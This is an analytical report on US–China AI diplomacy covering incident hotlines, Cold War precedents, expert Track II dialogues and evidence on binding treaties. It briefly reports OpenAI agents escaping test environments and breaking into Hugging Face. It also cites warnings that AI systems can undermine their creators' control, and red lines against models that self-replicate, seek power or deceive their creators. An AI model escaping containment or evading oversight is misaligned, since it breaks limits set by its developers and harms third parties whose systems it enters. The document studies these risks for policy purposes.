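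The talks also depend on when the leaders meet. The steps announced in 2026 came at summits in Beijing and Washington or in the days before them. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials announced plans for the incident line before Trump and Xi had met. A summit forces agencies to finish their work and gives junior officials a mandate, but it also encourages them to settle for whatever they can announce on the day. There were nine weeks between the September announcement and the end of November, a short time for two bureaucracies to agree on definitions, staff and secure equipment.

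### An agreement between allies

The United States and Britain reached a useful result much faster. On 1 April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British technology secretary Michelle Donelan signed a non-binding memorandum between their countries' AI safety institutes, which took effect at once. The institutes promised to align their methods, share information, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test. By the end of the year, they had jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results.

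Several conditions made this easier. The two countries had shared intelligence for decades, and neither expected the other to use a test result against it. Their new institutes had similar jobs, and the technical staff could call each other directly. Both institutes also depended on the same few companies to grant access voluntarily, so cooperation spared those companies two unrelated sets of tests.

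Trade disputes affected the work even between allies. In September 2025 the two governments signed a wider technology deal that promised more cooperation between the institutes, but in December the United States suspended it because of disagreements over trade. Allies can usually tolerate such interruptions because their officials have many other ways to talk, whereas the United States and China may have very few left if they lose one.

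### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel consists of people, rules and habits as much as equipment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, listed three elements: designated points of contact, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Yuyuan Tantian added deadlines, a list of what information to share and consequences for a government that fails to report.

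| Step | What happens | What the governments must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A company or agency notices that a model has done something dangerous | What developers have to monitor |
| Domestic report | The company tells its own government | A legal duty and a deadline |
| Grading | Officials compare the event with an agreed list | Which events are serious enough |
| Notice | A duty officer sends a short message to the other capital | Who is on duty, and how soon they must write |
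| Reply | The other side confirms receipt and asks questions | Who may answer without waiting for permission |
| Response | Each side contains the incident and shares what the other needs to protect itself | How much technical detail to reveal |
| Review | Officials go over the case later | How often to meet, and whether companies attend |

If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had attacked a Chinese cloud company instead, its engineers would have seen hundreds of agents working together from American servers, which could easily have looked like a state operation. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of mistake, in which one side takes a technical failure for an attack. The American side could promptly send a message explaining that the agents had escaped from a test, identifying the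 servers they were using and asking what damage they had done.

The American government could send that message only if it knew what had happened. OpenAI would have been the first to find out, and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the plan. Reporting deadlines also differ between the two countries. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. China's cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident. If Washington had to wait two weeks for a company to report to California, its alert would be of little use to Beijing.

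The other side must also decide whether to believe the message. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion by American agents is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. They expect the United States to send a warning after 80% of accidents, and to send the same warning after 10% of deliberate attacks to disguise them as accidents. A warning would then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to about 89%. If they expected Washington to disguise 40% of its attacks, the estimate would rise to only about 67%. Server logs or other evidence that is hard to fake would make the warning more persuasive.

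Once the channel exists, Chinese officials can also learn from silence, which would have been much less informative before. With the first set of numbers, the chance of an accident falls from 50% to about 18% if no warning arrives. A government that agrees to a channel and then fails to notice an accident, or spends a day debating internally whether to report it, could therefore make a misunderstanding more likely. This is a good reason to start with a narrow list of incidents that each side is confident it can detect.

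Governments will find some incidents much easier to report than others. When a model has already damaged systems in the other country, that country will probably find out anyway, and an early explanation helps both sides. When a model escapes inside an American laboratory and causes no harm abroad, a report would mostly embarrass the company and reveal to Beijing what the model can do. A reporting channel may therefore work well for incidents that cause harm abroad but carry almost no reports of near misses at home, even though the near misses might teach both countries more.

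### What happened on the older lines

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages took up to half a day to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. It carried typed text because written messages are less likely to be mistranslated and give leaders time to think. Operators at both ends tested the line every hour.

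The Soviet government first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours. Over the next few days the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, on 8 June, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI incident channel would need to let one side explain a sudden action in the same way, before the other misreads it.

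In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a cyber successor to the line. They agreed to ask about worrying cyber incidents through their existing nuclear risk reduction centres, and added a direct phone line between senior officials. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia received the warning but denied responsibility, so the channel could not settle the dispute.

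Fewer calls have got through between Washington and Beijing, which set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. The next year, American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin spoke by phone six days later. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and Chinese officials again left American calls unanswered for hours. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the surveillance plane's 24 American crew members for 11 days after their emergency landing.

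A hotline between the two defence ministries, agreed in 2008, has a similar record. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained that calls on such hotlines went unanswered. In February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused.

Other talks have succeeded. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Milley later told the Senate that he had wanted to reassure Li. The calls went through, and both officers had enough authority for the assurance to matter.

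The calls went unanswered for political reasons, not because the equipment was broken. Chinese officers often can't speak for their country until the leadership has settled its position, which may take days in a crisis. Chinese officials have also compared such lines to a seat belt that encourages a speeding driver. On this view, American ships and aircraft should prevent accidents by staying further from China's coast, and a reliable hotline would only make it safer for them to come close. A similar objection could arise for AI if one side thought the other was using the channel to excuse reckless training runs.

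The two maritime agreements show why rules and regular meetings matter. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years of their ships bumping each other and their aircraft flying dangerously close. It required captains to keep clear of ships in formation, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks on the other side's vessels. Naval officers met every year to review incidents. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But the agreement didn't stop deliberate acts. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea.

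By contrast, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998, set up meetings about safety at sea but contained no rules of conduct or emergency line. It was in force when the planes collided near Hainan. China cancelled its meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until April 2024. The American–Soviet agreement gave officers something specific to do in an encounter and a fixed occasion to complain afterwards, which probably explains much of the difference.

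The September agreement on AI currently looks more like the 1998 agreement than the 1972 one, because it provides for talks and contact but has no public rules about what to report. These comparisons are limited because by 1972 both navies had been through enough dangerous encounters to want rules, and their ships were easy to see. An AI incident may spread through servers in several countries before anyone identifies the model.

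### Is it worth talking to a rival?

Supporters of the talks think the two countries can start cooperating before they trust each other. Sun argues that an alert system requires only that both accept they share certain weaknesses. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, considered the New York meeting a success because both sides agreed to continue. He expected harder topics, such as AI weapons, to wait until the two sides had built some trust. Private meetings between American and Chinese experts can help governments prepare to discuss such topics.

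Sceptics doubt the talks will change what either country does. Harjani thought an alert system was easily achievable but asked whether anyone would use it effectively, and expected it to do little to slow the competition. Bessent negotiates with Beijing about shared risks while also saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In an essay that Lim and Kok discuss, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development for the sake of safety but warned that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger.

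Distrust between the two governments has grown. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their outputs. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and Beijing called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe the accusation have reason to worry that talks about testing methods would give Chinese laboratories something else to copy. Chinese officials suspect that the United States uses safety as an argument for keeping China behind.

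The closest earlier test of a US–China promise on technology gives each side some support. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms, and they set up a hotline for disputes. The security firm FireEye found that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply by 2016, although the decline began about a year before the agreement. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was violating the agreement. The promise may have restrained China for a time, but the restraint didn't last once relations worsened.

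An alert channel should be easier to keep than that promise, because neither government has to give up something valuable every day. It also costs very little. Even if Beijing ignored half of the American messages, the rest could still prevent a mistake, as long as American officials didn't take each silence as proof of hostility. The sceptics have a stronger case when politicians present the channel as progress towards safer models. Abiri points out in Caixin that incident reports are useful only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

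Bessent has put checks on new models before release on the American agenda, but China's public summary doesn't mention them. Such checks could delay releases, so an agreement on them would need verification. The incident channel needs much less verification. Either government could show that it is serious about the channel by publicly naming the office that will answer and sending a daily test message.

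## What have expert dialogues on AI achieved?

American and Chinese officials held no confirmed AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026, but private experts from the two countries kept meeting, in Venice, Munich, Shanghai, Beijing and London. They agreed on definitions, lists of dangers and research priorities, and sometimes presented the results directly to officials. It is much harder to show that any government acted differently because of these meetings.

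### How organisers run a meeting

In July 2019, after a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, Brookings Institution staff asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about holding talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) described this in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025). The first round took place that October. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

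Who funds a dialogue can affect who listens to it. Guest and colleagues say the Pugwash Conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. They recommend foundations with no strong tie to a political party and no reputation for being hostile or soft towards the countries taking part. Their guide draws on past scientific meetings, handbooks by experienced mediators and their own knowledge of AI policy. But the handbooks are mostly about ending violent conflicts, and Guest and colleagues say they had little experience of AI safety dialogues themselves, so their advice is best treated as an informed guess.

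Organizers look for participants who have good contacts in the groups they hope to influence, and who will look beyond official positions and respect the rules. They prefer technical researchers, because a technical question is more likely to have an answer that both sides can work towards. Experts from third countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. But of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research, all except the United States, China and India were clear American allies, so inviting more countries can leave the Chinese side outnumbered.

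Most of these meetings last two to four days, often on neutral ground such as Switzerland or Singapore. Organisers plan shared meals and excursions because people who get on are more likely to call each other later. The facilitator tries to keep the discussion from turning into a negotiation. Guest and colleagues cite an example from a mediator named Jones, who worked with two groups that each thought its own side's politics was messy and the other's was orderly. Each was therefore waiting for the other to move first, and Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out. When a large group is stuck, a few specialists may make more progress by meeting separately.

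Organisers produce joint texts in different ways. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing described below, scientists held discussions and worked on a statement on the first day, then took it to officials on the second. In Singapore, the writers circulated a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments. Nobody has a formal veto, because anyone who dislikes a text can refuse to sign it. But organisers want well-known names from both countries, so those people have considerable influence over the wording.

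Guest and colleagues expected most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations afterwards, so a public statement may not be the main product. That makes sense, but it means outsiders can't see much of what a dialogue achieves, and organisers can claim success with little risk of contradiction.

### How a meeting can do harm

Guest and colleagues worry that discussing AI's dangers will also persuade people of its power, which could leave participants more committed to competition than before. They have repeatedly seen people respond to warnings about catastrophe by wanting their own side to build the technology faster. They suggest that facilitators focus on accidents that would hurt everyone and spend little time on military uses.

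Colleagues or politicians may also accuse participants of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission, and safety researchers could lose influence at home as a result. Organisers can reduce this risk by making clear that everyone speaks only for themselves and by inviting people with different views of the other country.

Leaks of technical know-how are probably a smaller problem. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and people at a US–China meeting tend to be careful. Organisers can also set rules against sharing specifics and leave out researchers who work on making models more powerful. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* adds that participants may reveal how capable their country's offensive systems are, a risk that matters more to governments.

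The advice to avoid military topics seems too cautious for some groups. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks focus on national security, and their best-known result concerns nuclear weapons. Former defence officials are used to discussing such subjects with a rival, though computer scientists might find it harder.

### Five statements from the scientists

Computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. The Safe AI Forum organises the series, usually with a local partner. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for the latest meeting, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

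| Meeting | What the scientists recommended |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between governments, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
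| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing and monitoring, red lines that others can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The statements became more specific over time. In Venice, the scientists proposed that national AI safety authorities jointly commit to registering models and to other disclosures, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which includes the text of the statement, shows that they also suggested enforcement, for example by letting only companies that met global standards into a market. Robert Trager, whose certification scheme relies on trade in a similar way, signed the statement. Expert statements often gather ideas already published elsewhere, so it is hard to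 credit the meeting when a government later adopts one.

In Shanghai the scientists warned that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. A year later, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. In the London statement, the scientists wrote that, on current trends, groups with minimal capacity would within a year gain access to some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have, a forecast that people can check by next spring.

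In the London text, the scientists also wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The full text appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an article from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The scientists also called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. They treated their own dialogue as a complement to binding rules for measures like these, which delay products and cost money.

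### Seven years of Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has met more often and less publicly. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, an essay collection from Tsinghua CISS. Nearly 40 people attended the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, has led the American side.

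Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, said in the Brookings webinar that the founders feared an arms race driven by misunderstanding. They thought norms on nuclear proliferation had begun between two powers and then spread, and they hoped norms on AI would do the same. The experts then discussed how a military system should identify targets, what data its makers should train it on and how to keep it within international law.

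The participants soon found that they lacked shared definitions. Each side worked on a glossary of AI terms, and the teams published the results in August 2024, nearly five years after the first round. In Chinese, the word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, and participants in another dialogue noted that it doesn't correspond neatly to what Americans mean by "AI security". Officials will need to do similar work on terms if they want to define a reportable AI incident, and few of them have time for it.

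Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar who takes part in the dialogue, said on a Brookings podcast that its progress had been "very jagged" and that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. Xiao thought the talks had built understanding among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited the results. Her assessment seems fair. The glossaries and a set of essays on military AI, including Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, are useful, but they are not binding on any army.

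### Dialogues with AI as one topic among several

The National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-US Green Fund. Its eighth round took place in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records what the former officials, academics and industry experts agreed. They recommended official talks on safety testing to make the two countries' methods compatible rather than identical. They wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to discuss how people might lose control of AI, in a forum protected from other disputes between the two governments. They also proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres.

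The same document also covers chips, rare earths and mobile networks. The participants asked both governments to narrow their export controls. That may be sensible trade policy, but it gives a sceptical American official a reason to distrust the document's safety proposals. As with the official trade talks, a broad agenda attracts important people but also ties AI safety to other disputes.

The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Representatives of Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met Americans, including people from the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The agenda covered AI, political trust and trade. The official talks in New York were less than four weeks away, so participants could have passed on what they heard while it was still useful.

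In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand to discuss AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons, according to Herzog, Berke and colleagues' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026). *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* requires, among other things, that civilian and military authorities be able to audit any AI system that supports nuclear decisions.

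### Singapore's research agenda

Singapore's government convenes a dialogue with the more modest aim of agreeing on what safety researchers should study. It first met in April 2025, and its second meeting, on 18–19 May 2026, had more than 100 participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, presents the results. The contributors included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as people from British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes. All of them contributed in a personal capacity.

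The document builds on the International AI Safety Report and other research plans. It leaves out policy and divides technical work into assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after release and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because misuse and failures had increased despite efforts to prevent them. Other new priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and safeguards that users can't easily remove from downloadable models. A companion report on AI agents includes principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs.

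Casper and Mindermann compare this cooperation to that between Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for customers. The comparison works for much of the list. A better test for dangerous abilities, for example, helps everyone and gives nobody a large commercial lead, so an informal process can be enough if researchers and funders follow the agenda. Some of the research could also help a treaty. The participants want hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets, which would make verification much easier to accept.

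But agreeing to study a problem doesn't oblige anyone to fix it, and a research agenda can't supply the stronger incentives and accountability that Casper and Mindermann say are needed in addition to better methods. They acknowledge that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods.

### Tracing an idea into government

Organisers of expert dialogues have an interest in claiming influence, and governments rarely say where they got an idea. A claim of influence is more credible if officials attended the meeting or received its proposals soon afterwards, and if distinctive wording or an unusual idea from it then appears in an official text. It is less credible if the government would probably have reached the same position without the dialogue.

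The scientists presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This account comes from the organisers' side, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. Two months later, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, urged participants at the Seoul summit to work towards agreed red lines. The companies there made a similar promise, to name intolerable risks. Zhang Peng, chief executive of one of those companies, Zhipu, had signed the Beijing statement.

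However, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks with risk thresholds in 2023, so the companies that made the Seoul promise had existing frameworks to copy. The Beijing meeting may have had more influence on a Chinese company's decision to join than on what the companies promised.

The London statement came before an American executive order on early access to AI models, but it may not have influenced the order, because both were probably responses to the same model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, ten days before the London meeting began, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to the model because of its hacking ability, as Herzog and colleagues recount. Later that month, the scientists recommended early access to powerful models for people who defend computer systems, and early access for public authorities to systems with dangerous biological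 abilities. The executive order, issued in June, set up a voluntary scheme for early access to new models.

Experts also raised the idea of an incident channel before governments agreed to one. Xiao proposed stronger communication about major AI incidents in an essay written before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and included in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. The two governments agreed on a channel in September. They might have done so without her essay, since they had operated hotlines for decades and the attack on Hugging Face in July gave them an obvious reason to want one for AI. But the essay shows that the idea was acceptable to a well-connected Chinese expert, which may have encouraged American officials if they read it.

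One case suggests that expert preparation can fail even when available. In April 2024, Brookings published ideas from its dialogue and said the two teams would support both governments. The official talks took place in Geneva five weeks later, and Hass has since called them "shambolic". Years of expert talks had not given the two governments a common agenda.

### Did experts prepare the nuclear statement?

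Kahl said in the Brookings webinar that the two teams had found common ground on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud that Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima in November 2024. Forrest went further and attributed the progress to the glossary. Brookings' announcement of the webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?*, lists agreement on the principle among the dialogue's contributions. A writer for China-US Focus makes the broader claim that Track 2 talks laid "an important foundation" for official ones.

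It supports the claim that Kahl and Fu Ying had both held high office and could reach current senior officials. The experts had also discussed this particular principle before the presidents endorsed it, which is stronger evidence than a general call for cooperation would have been.

Other causes are plausible. The United States had made the promise publicly in 2022, when Kahl was still running policy at the Pentagon, so the idea may have passed from the government into the dialogue rather than the reverse. In November 2023, Breaking Defense reported that the Biden administration was pushing for global norms on military AI and that China seemed receptive on nuclear command. The official talks in Geneva came six months before the Lima statement. In his essay for CISS, Sun Chenghao presents the statement as a step in official diplomacy after Geneva and calls Track 2 a "supplementary channel".

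The disagreement is about how likely the governments were to agree on a nuclear statement without the expert talks, because the case for the dialogue depends on that. Let *p* be the chance of a statement with the talks and *q* the chance without them, and assume the talks did not make it less likely. Since the statement did happen, the chance that it depended on the talks is (*p* − *q*)/*p*. To use invented numbers, if *p* was 60% and *q* was 50%, this is about 17%. If *q* was only 20%, it is about 67%.

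The American promise of 2022 and the signs of Chinese interest in 2023 suggest that *q* was fairly high. The glossary probably made little difference, because the Lima sentence contains hardly any technical language. The dialogue may have reassured officials in Beijing that the principle was not a trap, since their own specialists had examined it with Americans for years. The expert talks probably helped, but the public evidence doesn't show that the statement depended on them. A draft that passed from the experts to a ministry, or a Chinese official's account of the decision, would make the case for their influence much stronger.

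### What the low price leaves out

Expert dialogues are quick and cheap to start. Brookings and Tsinghua held their first round about three months after their first conversation, half the time the two governments needed to arrange their Geneva talks. Organizers have to pay for travel, rooms, interpreters and a few staff, but they don't need a vote in a legislature, and a failed meeting embarrasses hardly anyone. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, said on the Brookings podcast that governments have "total deniability" about the outcome. He added that officials have little time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders for them.

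Expert dialogues cost little, but they depend on donors and governments. A donor can lose interest or have its own cause. At the 2025 webinar, Forrest used his welcoming remarks to promote a slogan about protecting civilians in war, while Kahl stressed that Brookings was independent. Governments can also stop a meeting by refusing visas. Participants in the National Committee's dialogue asked the United States to make it easier for Chinese chip and AI scholars to attend conferences, and to avoid "unjustified visa denials".

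The dialogues also depend heavily on a small circle of people. Nine of the 14 members of Singapore's steering committee in 2026 had attended at least one IDAIS meeting, including all four founders. Meserole was also on the committee. These people know and trust each other, which speeds up the work. But because many of the same people took part in both the IDAIS and Singapore meetings, similar conclusions from the two are weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than they appear. A few retirements or political scandals could also do a lot of damage to the dialogues.

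Finally, expert dialogues need both governments to tolerate them. Kyle Chan said at a Brookings event in October 2026 that it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Experts can recommend an incident channel, but they still need the governments' consent, because only a government can order its officials to answer it.

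### Can Chinese participants speak for themselves?

Many Chinese participants work for institutions close to the state. Guest and colleagues cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which in 2023 received money from the central and city governments and also developed advanced models. Its leaders signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice. Two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to China's industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement. Such people may be unable to criticise their government, and an American listener can't easily tell whether they are giving their own opinions or following instructions.

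Some of what Chinese experts publish follows the official line. In her essay, Xiao asks Washington to change its "mindset" and stop treating China only as a rival, without asking Beijing for a similar change. But the Chinese signatories in Shanghai supported compulsory safety tests, which would apply to Chinese companies too. Statements like that are more informative to American readers than familiar complaints about export controls.

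Closeness to government can also be an advantage. A participant who can arrange a meeting with a minister may be more useful for getting an idea to people in power than an independent professor who can't. Such a participant also has a lot to lose, so their signature on a statement suggests that Beijing at least tolerates the idea. Guest and colleagues recommend that participants learn how much influence each of the others has, so that they don't feel betrayed when an institution ignores what its representative said.

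American participants have loyalties as well. Kahl came from the Pentagon, and Sam Bowman, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, works for Anthropic. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) warns more generally that some scientists bring political bias to their work and that policymakers can use "independent" experts for their own ends. Dialogues probably work best with a mix of people, including some who can speak freely and others who can pass on what they hear.

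IDAIS may have weaker ties to the American government than to the Chinese government. It describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025, but mentions no comparable session with American officials at any of its first four dialogues. Its Western scientists may be freer to speak than their Chinese colleagues, but that is of limited use if no American officials have agreed to listen.

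## Do binding agreements work better in other fields?

AI diplomacy is too new to show whether treaties restrain states better than promises do, and the Council of Europe's convention hasn't taken effect yet. Trade, human rights, weapons control and banking have much longer records. Researchers have tried to measure what treaties change in such fields, and their results suggest that a binding text is not enough by itself.

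### Most treaties show no measurable effect

The largest attempt to measure treaties' effects is a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, his team spent ten years on it, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

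Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security) had no measurable effect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour, although it was not about children.

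Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because each extra government weakens the text. Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signature, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force.

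Poirier and Hoffman think this timing shows that negotiations themselves change governments' behaviour, through publicity and contact between officials. If so, negotiations may be worthwhile even if they don't produce a ratified treaty. But governments may also sign when they already intend to change a policy, and researchers would then attribute to the signature a change that was already under way.

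States choose which treaties to join and what to put in them, which makes most of these findings hard to interpret. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, which would make the treaties look harmful. States may accept sanctions mainly where they expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Security treaties are particularly hard to judge, since nobody can observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

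To combine studies that measured different things, the team converted their results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic divides an estimated effect by its standard error, so a small effect in a large sample can score as high as a large effect in a small one. The review is therefore better evidence on whether treaties have effects than on how large those effects are. Even the favorable evidence on trade is less certain than it looks. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found that they varied widely in size, statistical significance and sign.

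The review also doesn't compare treaties with non-binding agreements on the same problem. It gives good reason to doubt that an AI treaty without penalties would achieve much, but no reason to think that a voluntary declaration would achieve more.

### Do more formal promises last longer?

The United States allows a closer comparison because it can make similar agreements in several ways. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tracked 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012, using methods from medical research on patient survival. Treaties, which need two-thirds of the Senate, lasted longer than comparable executive agreements that Congress approved by simple majorities. Nyarko concluded that without treaties, the United States would lose a way to show that it is serious.

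Both kinds of agreement are binding, so Nyarko's result is about the value of broad domestic consent and provides little evidence about how long a non-binding agreement would last.

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) objected that many agreements end because the parties planned it that way, and compared this to a patient who stops going to hospital because a broken leg has healed. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on American farm exports, adjusting the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method could count each expiry as a failure, although the cooperation continued.

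She examined 76 agreements involving the United States, from a random sample of 234 agreements worldwide. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed end date. The sample is small, and she did not rerun Nyarko's analysis with end dates included, so treaties may still be somewhat more durable. But her explanation is plausible, and it implies that a government can't make an agreement more reliable just by choosing a more formal type.

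Her best example for AI is coffee. In 1962, exporting and importing countries agreed on export quotas to steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A fixed term resolved the dispute because everyone knew the shares could be renegotiated later. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the first agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one. A permanent cap on computing power would create a similar dispute, since a country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept its current rank for ever, though it might accept a two-year cap.

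### Governments are using fewer treaties anyway

In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) argue that the United States increasingly uses non-binding agreements instead of treaties and executive agreements. By their count, President Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about 5. Donald Trump sent 5 in total in the first three and a half years of his first term. Executive agreements also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. To study non-binding agreements, they built two databases containing more than 3,000 American ones, partly by filing freedom of information requests with over 20 federal agencies. Experts and officials in many other countries told them of a similar shift.

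This growth doesn't show that non-binding agreements work well, because the databases record what governments promised, not whether they kept those promises. American presidents also had reasons to prefer non-binding agreements that were unrelated to how well they worked. They could make one on almost any subject without asking Congress, and until September 2023 they generally didn't have to report or publish it. When members of Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that passing one had become "physically impossible".

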